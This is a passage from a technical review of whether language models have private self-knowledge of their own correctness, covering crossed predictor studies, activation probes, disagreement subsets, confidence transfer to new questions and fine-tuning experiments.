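If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor might do better when trained on many models' responses. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU responses of eight models, including its own, and compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's responses. The shared predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the separate ones, and its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher. It was better for all eight targets, including Qwen3-8B itself, where training on all eight models' responses gave an AUROC of 0.867 and training only on Qwen3-8B's own gave 0.835.

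The shared predictor had eight times as many graded responses to learn from as each separate one, which may account for some of the gain. It also saw the responses, and the results suggest that it learned to judge better whether answers were correct. In a version that showed only the final answer letter, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, while the single-model predictors scored 0.810. The shared predictor also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model whose graded responses it had never seen, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded responses (0.876 against 0.853).

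These comparisons show that a good confidence score can come from a model other than the one that gave the answer. They provide less evidence about whether a model has private information before it answers. In the condition without answers, the shared predictor was still about two points more accurate than the separate ones, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the same questions being easy for different models.

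### One scale of difficulty, many thresholds

Moran and Whiting measured how much of 20 models' confidence was shared between models. Before each question, they asked the model whether it could answer, and recorded a single yes or no. Nobody had trained the models for this task. The six benchmarks covered general facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific code.

The study used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that explain why many measurements rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, a single scale of mathematical ability may account for most of the variation in both marks. Here, the measurements are 20 models' judgments of the same questions, and the hidden scale is how hard a question seems.

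The ordinary correlation between two models' yes-or-no judgments can be low just because one model says yes more often. Suppose two models rank all questions by difficulty in the same order, but one says yes to the easiest 20% and the other to the easiest 80%. The correlation between their judgments is only 0.25. Moran and Whiting instead used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes or no comes from comparing a hidden, continuous score with a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the hidden scores, which would be 1 for these two models.

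The researchers gave the models SQuAD questions without the Wikipedia passages that normally accompany them. One scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the models differed mainly in their thresholds. One scale also dominated for academic and legal questions, but less strongly. For mathematics and code, the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

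Performance on SQuAD also followed one main scale, and a question's position on it correlated at 0.59 with its position on the confidence scale. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions that 10% to 90% of models answered correctly and 10% to 90% were confident about. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions leaves less variation for the two scales to share.

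A more direct test compares two models on questions where one predicts it will answer correctly and the other predicts it won't. It measures whether the model that predicted success is more likely to be the only one that answers correctly. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems.

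Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose a strong model and a weak one rank questions by difficulty in the same way but have different thresholds for predicting that they will answer correctly. On questions of medium difficulty, the strong model will correctly predict success and the weak one will correctly predict failure. These predictions require only an estimate of each model's general ability. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on SQuAD and every other benchmark except MathBench, a set of competition mathematics problems.

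On MathBench, τ averaged 0.072 and stayed about the same for models of similar accuracy. But the effect came from pairs that combined a reasoning model with an ordinary one, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary models showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their chain of thought and then answered based on the result. This is a sensible way to judge, but it relies on attempting the problem rather than on prior knowledge of what the model can do.

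A single yes or no can miss private information, because a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both say yes. To get finer scores, Moran and Whiting chose seven combinations of model and benchmark and sampled each judgment 20 times. In six of the seven, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's correctness better than its own repeated judgments did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 using the average of all the models and 0.622 using its own judgments.

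Averaging many judges' scores removes noise, so the group's average could predict better than a model's own score even if each model had some private information about itself. A fairer test is whether a model's own score improves a predictor that already has the group's average.

### Questions that only one model gets right

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary test sets hide private signals because models so often get the same questions right and wrong. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

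Agreement between two models can hide the signal each has about its own correctness. Suppose models A and B each answer half the questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A predictor given B's correctness on every question, with no access to A, would predict A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. So if A's own signal is noisy, a probe on A's activations may do no better than one on B's, even though each model has information that the other lacks.

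Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. For each target model, they compared a probe trained on its own activations with probes trained on activations from the other models and from a text-embedding model. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka, and the math questions came from MATH and GSM1K.

On the full test sets, outside probes predicted a model's correctness about as well as the model's own probe did for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on facts. The exception was Gemma, whose own probe did better on facts. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so its advantage may come from representing questions better in general.

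The researchers then tested the same probes on the disagreement subsets, which had between about 800 and 2,300 factual questions for each model pair and dataset. They did not retrain the probes on these questions because B is right exactly when A is wrong, so a retrained outside probe could predict whether A was right by reversing B's signal.

A model's own probe now beat the best outside probe for all three models on all three factual datasets, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the outside models, the differences in AUROC for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The reported differences and percentages imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so they barely distinguished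 the questions their model would get right from those it would get wrong.

Those figures average over layers, but the advantage depends on depth. It was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. At the best layer, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. Ashuach and colleagues see this as consistent with memory retrieval, since early layers mostly process the wording of a question and later ones retrieve stored facts.

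The mathematics datasets did not show this pattern. On MATH, the gap stayed close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, outside probes did better at most depths, although that dataset's disagreement subsets had only 142 to 216 problems. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

### Whether disagreement subsets are too unusual

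Disagreement subsets contain many questions at the edge of what the models know, so results on them may not hold for other questions. Many of the disagreements are also due to chance. If two models each have an independent, even chance of getting a question right, they will disagree on half of such questions, and no probe can predict which model will be right. This may partly explain the low AUROCs.

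Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that hard questions might change the activations in a way that happens to favour a model's own probe. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt all probes equally, but the outside probes got much worse while the models' own probes kept an advantage.

This reply is incomplete, because selecting questions on which the models disagree hurts the outside probes in particular. In the example with 80% agreement, the predictor that reads B's knowledge perfectly has an AUROC of 0.80 on all questions. On the disagreement subset, its AUROC is 0, because it is confident exactly when A is wrong. A's own probe could therefore score higher without any private information about A, just because the outside probe relies on B's signal, which points the wrong way on these questions.

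The finding is still evidence against the view that no model's activations contain private information. If none did, selecting questions by which model answered them correctly would not favour a model's own probe so consistently. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much a model's own activations contribute. An auditor could measure that on the full test set, without selecting questions by outcome, by training one probe on another model's activations and a second on both models' activations together. Any improvement of the second probe over the first would come from information that the other model's activations didn't supply.

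A private signal may also reflect something less specific than a stored fact. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the model a sentence saying that the text discussed them, and trained probes to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes kept 54% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the full questions on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Most of the signal seems to come from the people and things in a question rather than from what it asks about them.

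Familiarity of this kind can differ between models. If A's training text covered a minor composer more thoroughly than B's did, A will answer more questions about the composer correctly. A probe that detected only how familiar the composer was to A, and not whether A had stored any particular fact, could then beat an outside probe on the disagreement subset.

### Consistency as a private signal

Another candidate is output consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics unlike those in training, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81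 with accuracy.

Consistency depends on the model's own weights, so it is model-side information. But a model can favour a wrong answer as strongly as a right one, so consistency is not the same as knowledge. On many questions where the Qwen model reliably chose the wrong option, its trained confidence was far too high. If other trained scores also rely on consistency, this would help explain why models have so little advantage in predicting themselves. When two models disagree, the wrong one may be as consistent as the right one.

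On questions close to the training data, confidence followed accuracy instead. Yax and colleagues compare this to what an outside observer could learn from a model's past results, as Alice's friend does from the spreadsheet.

### Newer models that have already answered

In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Their method keeps a record of a model's graded attempts. For each new task, it finds the 50 most similar attempts, preferring those with a similar stated confidence, and calculates how many succeeded. It then shows the model this record, asks it to restate its confidence, and averages the two numbers.

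Giving a model another model's record of the same tasks lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. The models therefore differ in which kinds of task they fail, or at least in how their stated confidence relates to success. Using either difference to predict success does not require self-knowledge, because anyone with access to the graded attempts could keep the record.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits less easily with the shared scale of difficulty. They compared a model's right and wrong attempts only when the same number of the other three models had succeeded on both questions. The models' stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74, so it reflected more than this measure of difficulty. But the measure has only four levels, and questions within a level can still differ a lot in difficulty. The models also stated their confidence after solving the task,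 so they could use signs of trouble in their own solution, much as the reasoning models did on MathBench.

Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, have also had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats the crossed design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and reports that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their behaviour from their own measured history with an average correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same histories. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations written by different models did, even when those models were stronger.

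### Stated confidence and activations

The studies of correctness conflict less than their titles suggest, because Moran and Whiting tested what models say about themselves without training, while Ashuach and colleagues tested what a classifier can extract from activations. A signal that adds only 0.015 to 0.034 to a probe's AUROC, on questions chosen to reveal it, could easily disappear when a model has to reduce its confidence to one yes or no. Activations can therefore contain private information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. The two studies agree on mathematics, where neither found a private signal in models that had not begun to solve the problem.

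Learned confidence falls between these cases. It can use the model's activations, but difficulty shared across models predicts far more of the grades. The crossed experiments, which test this kind of score most directly, suggest a self-advantage of about 0.01 in AUROC, if any.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how to interpret a small effect. Xiao and colleagues are right that another model's judgment can usually replace a model's own with little loss. This is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' claim that activations contain some private information about facts, because that information can be of little use on an ordinary test set.

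To test whether a particular trained score has a self-advantage, an auditor can run the crossed design in the answerless condition with a second model of similar ability, and calculate *s* from the four AUROCs. Each of the four combinations would need several training runs, because the likely advantage is about as large as the variation between runs.

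## Testing confidence on questions unlike the training questions

Crossed training tests for an AUROC advantage of about 0.01. Changing the test questions can produce much larger differences, because a shortcut works only while its cue predicts correctness. If famous entities are no easier than obscure ones in the new questions, a score that relies on fame should do badly, and if they are harder, it should do worse than chance, while a score that reflects stored facts should do about as well as before.

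Many transfer tests are less demanding than this. Researchers train a score on one set of questions and test it on another without checking whether the cues still predict correctness there. Popularity predicts accuracy on most sets of trivia questions, so a score based only on popularity would transfer between them. The popularity score in the earlier example gives 0.8 to every famous entity and 0.2 to every obscure one. Suppose an auditor tests it on a harder set, half famous and half obscure, where the model correctly answers 60% of the famous questions and 10% of the obscure ones. The score contains no information about the model's memory, yet its AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. Its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.15.

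### P(IK) outside trivia

Anthropic researchers developed P(IK) in 2022. They trained one version, for a 52-billion-parameter model, on TriviaQA alone, and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, short Python programs and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. They did not train either version on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
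|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions. This may have more to do with arithmetic than with self-knowledge. Problems with larger numbers tend to be harder, so any score that gives longer problems less confidence will rank them well.

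Calibration transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks, where P(IK) was generally too low. On LAMBADA, the model gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get. On arithmetic, P(IK) already ranked questions well before the model trained on them, and adding arithmetic to the training raised AUROC by only 0.059. But the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.042, so most of the original error was in calibration. Training on four tasks improved both AUROC and Brier score on GSM8K, but it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

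For these AUROCs, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's 30 sampled answers were right. This removes much of the luck in a single answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from studies that grade one answer per question.

### Why ranking can survive when calibration does not

If the new questions are harder, every score may be too high by a similar amount. That harms calibration but doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

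A small number of graded answers can recalibrate a confidence estimator on unfamiliar subjects. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a single estimator on the responses of seven language models, leaving out a whole group of subjects each time. About 100 graded answers from the missing subjects restored the estimator's calibration, but not the discrimination between correct and incorrect answers that it had lost.

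A confidence score can also keep most of its AUROC but become poorly calibrated when it is applied to a different model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a combination of six confidence signals to one family of models and applied it to another. Five of the six transfers had AUROCs between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 that the combinations reached on their own families. However, the combination fitted to Gemma 3 had a calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted to Olmo 3.

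The training method that transfers best can depend on the metric. *CALIBER* trained confidence on mathematics and tested it on science and trivia questions. Rival methods sometimes ranked answers slightly better but had larger calibration errors. With a 30-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, one rival was better calibrated but ranked answers worse.

### Probes that transfer between kinds of fact

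The evidence for a general signal of correctness looks stronger in Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each, they took the activations at the last token of a TriviaQA question, before the model answered. They averaged these over the questions the model got right, giving μ₁, and over those it got wrong, giving μ₀. The "correctness direction" is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new question with activations h gets the score

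(h − μ) · w / |w|,

where μ is halfway between the two averages. The score measures how far the question lies toward the "right" side.

They compared this probe with the models' stated confidence and with classifiers trained on OpenAI embeddings of TriviaQA questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, with logistic regression as the embedding classifier.

| Test questions | Probe | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
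|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probe transferred well to other facts and to simple arithmetic, but it was nearly useless on GSM8K's word problems, where the baselines did no better. Outside GSM8K, the probe did worse than another method in two cases. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 on arithmetic, compared with 0.835 for its probe, and the embeddings did better than the probe on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B.

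On TriviaQA, a more flexible classifier on the embeddings beat the probe by 0.03 to 0.11 for all six models, but its advantage disappeared on other factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the embeddings supply spurious cues, while the activations contain a genuine signal of competence.

Popularity could explain much of the same pattern. The birth-year questions all have the same wording, so what a classifier learned about TriviaQA's topics and phrasing helps little there. The person's fame still predicts whether the model knows the answer, and the activations probably represent fame better than the embeddings do. The study had no popularity baseline, so its results don't show whether the classifier found a direction for fame or one for stored facts.

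Its examples suggest that the scores track fame. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, scores were highest for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein and lowest for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. The wrong answers with the highest scores were about the painter Kazimir Malevich and the writer A. A. Milne, who are also well known. These few extreme cases are weak evidence, but a score that measured popularity would produce a similar list.

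Confidence on arithmetic is harder to explain by entity popularity, since arithmetic involves no famous people or places. But small numbers appear in text more often than large ones, so a direction for general familiarity might cover both kinds of question, though nobody has tested this.

When the researchers trained a separate direction on each dataset, most of the directions from the smaller datasets were nearly at right angles to one another. They suspect that some directions capture cues specific to one dataset. The main exception was that the directions for cities and notable people were more alike. Both datasets ask about entities that differ in fame, so one would expect this similarity under either explanation.

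Cut-offs transferred badly even where the ranking was good. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but its accuracy was only 0.50 with the cut-off chosen on TriviaQA. Fitting both the direction and the cut-off to city questions raised accuracy to 0.77.

### Near and far from the training questions

Yax and colleagues looked more closely at what a trained confidence score tracks as questions become less familiar. They tested ten fairly small models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and a generated set of 120,000 arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total. The researchers assigned each topic entirely to either the training or the test set, and chose the split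 so that the models were about equally accurate on both.

They defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Equal probabilities give 0, and complete certainty gives 1. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if another one is.

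Researchers trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe at the end of the network to predict accuracy before the model answered, repeating the training five times for each model and dataset. On the test topics, the trained probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the percentages that models stated before training. Some of that gain may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of a written percentage.

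The next table shows the trained confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so positive numbers mean that the confidence followed accuracy more closely. The last column comes from a second experiment with the probe halfway through the network.

| Training questions | Test questions | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics, same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
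| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic, same dataset | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |

On held-out arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On science or medicine questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to tracking consistency.

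Yax and colleagues used text embeddings to measure each test question's average distance from its 100 nearest training questions. They also calculated whether confidence was closer to the question's accuracy or to its consistency. Across 38,581 test questions and five training sets, confidence tended to be closer to consistency for questions farther from the training questions, with a correlation of 0.49.

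Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With repeated passes over MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but never did so on the held-out topics. The researchers call the use of consistency first-person because it depends on the model's own state. They contrast it with the knowledge a model gains near the training data, which is the kind an outside observer has.

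The evidence that confidence follows accuracy on new but similar questions comes mostly from arithmetic, so it is hard to tell whether the result depends on the questions' similarity to the training questions or on the subject. The only held-out category was multiplication by a single digit, and the training questions included multiplication by longer numbers and addition and subtraction of single digits. The operator and the number of digits are visible in each question, so these surface cues may account for part of the close match between confidence and accuracy. The study has no question-only baseline to check this.

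The middle probe gives another reason for caution. It no longer followed accuracy much better than it followed consistency on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell from 0.49 to 0.07, so the arithmetic questions may have produced much of the original relationship. Yax and colleagues ran this version to check whether the end probe was picking up the output probabilities forming nearby. That is unlikely, because the middle probe still followed consistency.

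These results complicate the idea that only self-knowledge transfers. Consistency, which is model-side information, transferred, but it can't reveal errors the model makes consistently. On MedMCQA, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. A trained confidence score can therefore pass a transfer test without relying on surface cues and still be far too high for a common misconception.

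### Difficulty for people and for other models

A shift can also come from a change in the model, even when the questions stay the same. If a model reasons for longer, it solves some problems that it used to fail, so cues that predicted failure become less useful. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three reasoning settings. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, whose difficulty ratings come from students' results. They applied probes to the model's activations before it answered, to predict either this rating or the share of the model's attempts that succeeded. The table gives rank correlations for the probes and for a baseline that uses only the frequency of words in the problem.

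| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success, words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The activations indicate how hard people find a problem more clearly than they indicate whether the model will solve it. A probe could therefore use human difficulty as a shortcut, but this shortcut becomes less reliable as the model improves. On other mathematics sets, raising GPT-OSS's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% and lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64.

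The two targets aren't equally easy to predict, though. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five attempts per problem, and noisy labels lower any correlation. They made 50 attempts per problem with the Qwen model, so its gap between 0.87 and 0.64 is more trustworthy. At every reasoning setting, the probes for success also predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human ratings did, so they must have used something besides human difficulty. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

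A problem's difficulty for people is only moderately related to its difficulty for models. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured difficulty as the share of eight models that failed a problem. This measure correlated with human difficulty at 0.535 on the same competition problems and at 0.354 on HARP, another set of mathematics problems.

They then took only the problems that a given model had solved and measured how much its answers varied when they reworded each problem. This variation correlated with the other models' failure rate at 0.55 on the competition problems and 0.42 on HARP. The result suggests that consistency also reflects difficulty shared between models, although consistency over rewordings is not quite what Yax and colleagues measured. Some of the correlation may instead come from problems that the model solved once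 but couldn't solve reliably.

### Response length

Solution length had an even higher correlation with shared difficulty in that study, at 0.59 and 0.48. Unlike question length, it is known only after the model has answered, but anyone can measure it. Models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, so shorter responses are more likely to be correct.

Althoubi found that length transfers worse than the other signals tested. On the competition problems in MATH-500, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight open models. On four other benchmarks, the AUROC was lower for every model, by 0.08 to 0.22. This was the largest drop of any signal for six models and within 0.003 of the largest for the other two. The probability that a model assigned to its whole response predicted correctness better on the new benchmarks than on MATH-500 for six of the eight models.

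Answer format accounts for some of the decline. Length had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Multiple choice also limits every confidence signal, because no signal can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of four-option GPQA-Diamond science questions correctly. If it knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, then

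K + (1 − K)/4 = 0.386,

so K is 0.18, and 53% of its correct answers are lucky. A perfect signal would rank each known answer above every wrong one but do no better than chance on the guesses. Its AUROC would be 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.735. Agreement between the model's repeated answers scored 0.605, which is weak, but less so against a maximum of 0.735 than against 1.

Other signals can also depend on length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474. He recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside any new signal. Combining signals didn't solve the transfer problem either, since six of them fitted together on MATH-500 did no better than agreement alone on the other four benchmarks.

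### Building a shifted test

A single new dataset is a poor test because how much it differs from the training data is arbitrary. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes on data that differed progressively more from their training data. The probes performed adequately under limited shifts but deteriorated quickly beyond them, and existing tests often missed this failure. An auditor should therefore test at several distances from the training data, from unused questions on the same topics to subjects absent from training.

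Holding out topics means removing every question on a topic from the training set. Splitting by category name does not guarantee this, as the single-digit multiplication example shows, so the auditor should also measure how close the test questions are to the nearest training questions. The answer format should stay the same, so that a lower maximum score is not mistaken for a failure to transfer. As on ParaRel, a model tested on held-out topics can no longer benefit from learned topic success rates, but it can still benefit from entity popularity.

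The auditor can remove popularity as a cue by pairing each question the model got right with one of the same kind that it got wrong, about an entity with similar page views or, better, a similar count in the training text. Popularity alone should then have an AUROC of about 0.5, which the auditor can check directly, while a score based on stored facts should stay well above 0.5.

Matching discards most of the questions, and with only 200 right and 200 wrong answers, chance can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.06 in either direction. Matching also selects questions by whether the model answered them correctly, so a matched set can test ranking but not calibration. Page views barely distinguish obscure people from one another, so matching works better among entities whose popularity is easier to measure. Finally, matching lowers the AUROC of a score that combines popularity with imperfect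 information about stored facts, even if the score used popularity sensibly.

The auditor gets a clearer result by reversing the cue with hard questions about famous entities, such as the names of celebrities' grandparents, and easy questions about obscure ones, such as which country a French village is in. If the model gets 30% of the hard questions and 70% of the easy ones right, the popularity score's AUROC falls to 0.30, while the knowledge score's stays at 0.95.

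*Structured but Silent* (2026) applied this type of test to a different task, predicting which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted capability 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-only classifiers. The text-only classifiers are essential because they show how much the wording still reveals after the reversal.

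A learned confidence score might reflect only that questions about grandparents are hard and questions about countries are easy, and so pass the reversed test without any information about individual facts. The auditor should therefore run the question-only baseline on the reversed questions as well. If the baseline also ranks them better than chance, the reversal has left another cue in place.

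## Changing what the model knows and looking at its internal signals

New test questions can introduce new cues, as the questions about grandparents do. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the same question and changing what the model knows. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model where an obscure chemist was born. The question still has the same wording, topic and length, and the chemist's Wikipedia page gets the same number of views. A score based only on these cues would not change, so if the score rises, something inside the model must have caused it.

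Changing what a model knows is in principle the strongest test of whether a confidence score uses information from the model itself. But it is hard to add one fact without also making a name more familiar, damaging other facts or disrupting the score.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

The easiest way to give a model a fact is to write it in the prompt. For the rodeo question from 2022, adding a Wikipedia article raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. Kadavath and colleagues also supplied relevant articles for TriviaQA questions in general, and the average P(IK) rose even though they had trained it only on questions without articles. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

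They also gave the model hints for GSM8K problems. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of a correct solution. Incorrect hints, taken from the model's own failed attempts, produced lower scores than correct ones, though they still partly misled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered the score. P(IK) therefore depends on the content of the added text, not just its presence.

But anyone can read the prompt, so the added text is question-side information. Adding it may also leave the stored fact unchanged. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2024) reports that when a prompt gave Llama 2 7B a new fact, the new answer's score rose sharply while the old answer's stayed about the same or fell somewhat. *New News* (2025) found a clear gap between what models can do with news in the prompt and what they can do with it after ordinary fine-tuning. A confidence score could therefore work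 well for answers in the prompt but poorly for facts in the weights.

### Teaching facts by fine-tuning

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, changed the weights instead. They asked seven models whether they could answer each of a set of factual questions, and scored each response as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Then they fine-tuned the models on facts and asked again. In another version, they trained the models on the facts first and then on the yes-or-no judgment. The AUROC changes in the table are all relative to the original model.

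| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy gained from the facts | AUROC before | AUROC change after facts | AUROC change after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 2 points | 0.519 | −0.016 | +0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 6 points | 0.529 | −0.035 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 12 points | 0.739 | −0.220 | +0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 7 points | 0.724 | −0.042 | +0.100 |
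| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 6 points | 0.762 | +0.004 | +0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 4 points | 0.819 | −0.026 | +0.020 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 2 points | 0.672 | −0.038 | +0.063 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly after learning the facts, but six became worse at identifying which questions they could answer. Some said "no" to more questions they could now answer, while the larger Qwen models said "yes" to more they couldn't. Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment of what it can answer does not update automatically when its knowledge does.

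A score that depends on popularity would also produce this drop. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20% to 70% on obscure entities and from 80% to 90% on famous ones. The popularity score for each question stays the same, but its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.66 because fame now predicts correctness less well. The knowledge score's AUROC also falls, from 0.95 to 0.89, even though the score updates perfectly, because a larger share of the remaining errors are now on facts the model has stored but still gets wrong. A lower AUROC after teaching is therefore weak evidence that a score failed to follow the new knowledge.

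Fine-tuning may also have damaged the judgment itself. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B the answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, while AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, which is worse than guessing. On TriviaQA questions the model had not been taught, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6% and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519. A judgment that was merely out of date should have worsened mainly on the taught questions, so the model's judgment may have broken down in general, perhaps because training on short answers disturbed how the model handles yes-or-no questions.

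Training the judgment afterwards raised the AUROC above its original level in every model. But that training used new grades, so the updated model could have learned its success rates by topic as easily as self-knowledge.

### A score for each entity

The better design is to train a score, freeze it, and see how its values change on questions whose answers the model then learns. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) did this for whole entities. Its probe, KEEN, estimates what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. KEEN's only input is the model's activations as it reads the entity's name in the phrase "This document describes [entity]", averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the network.

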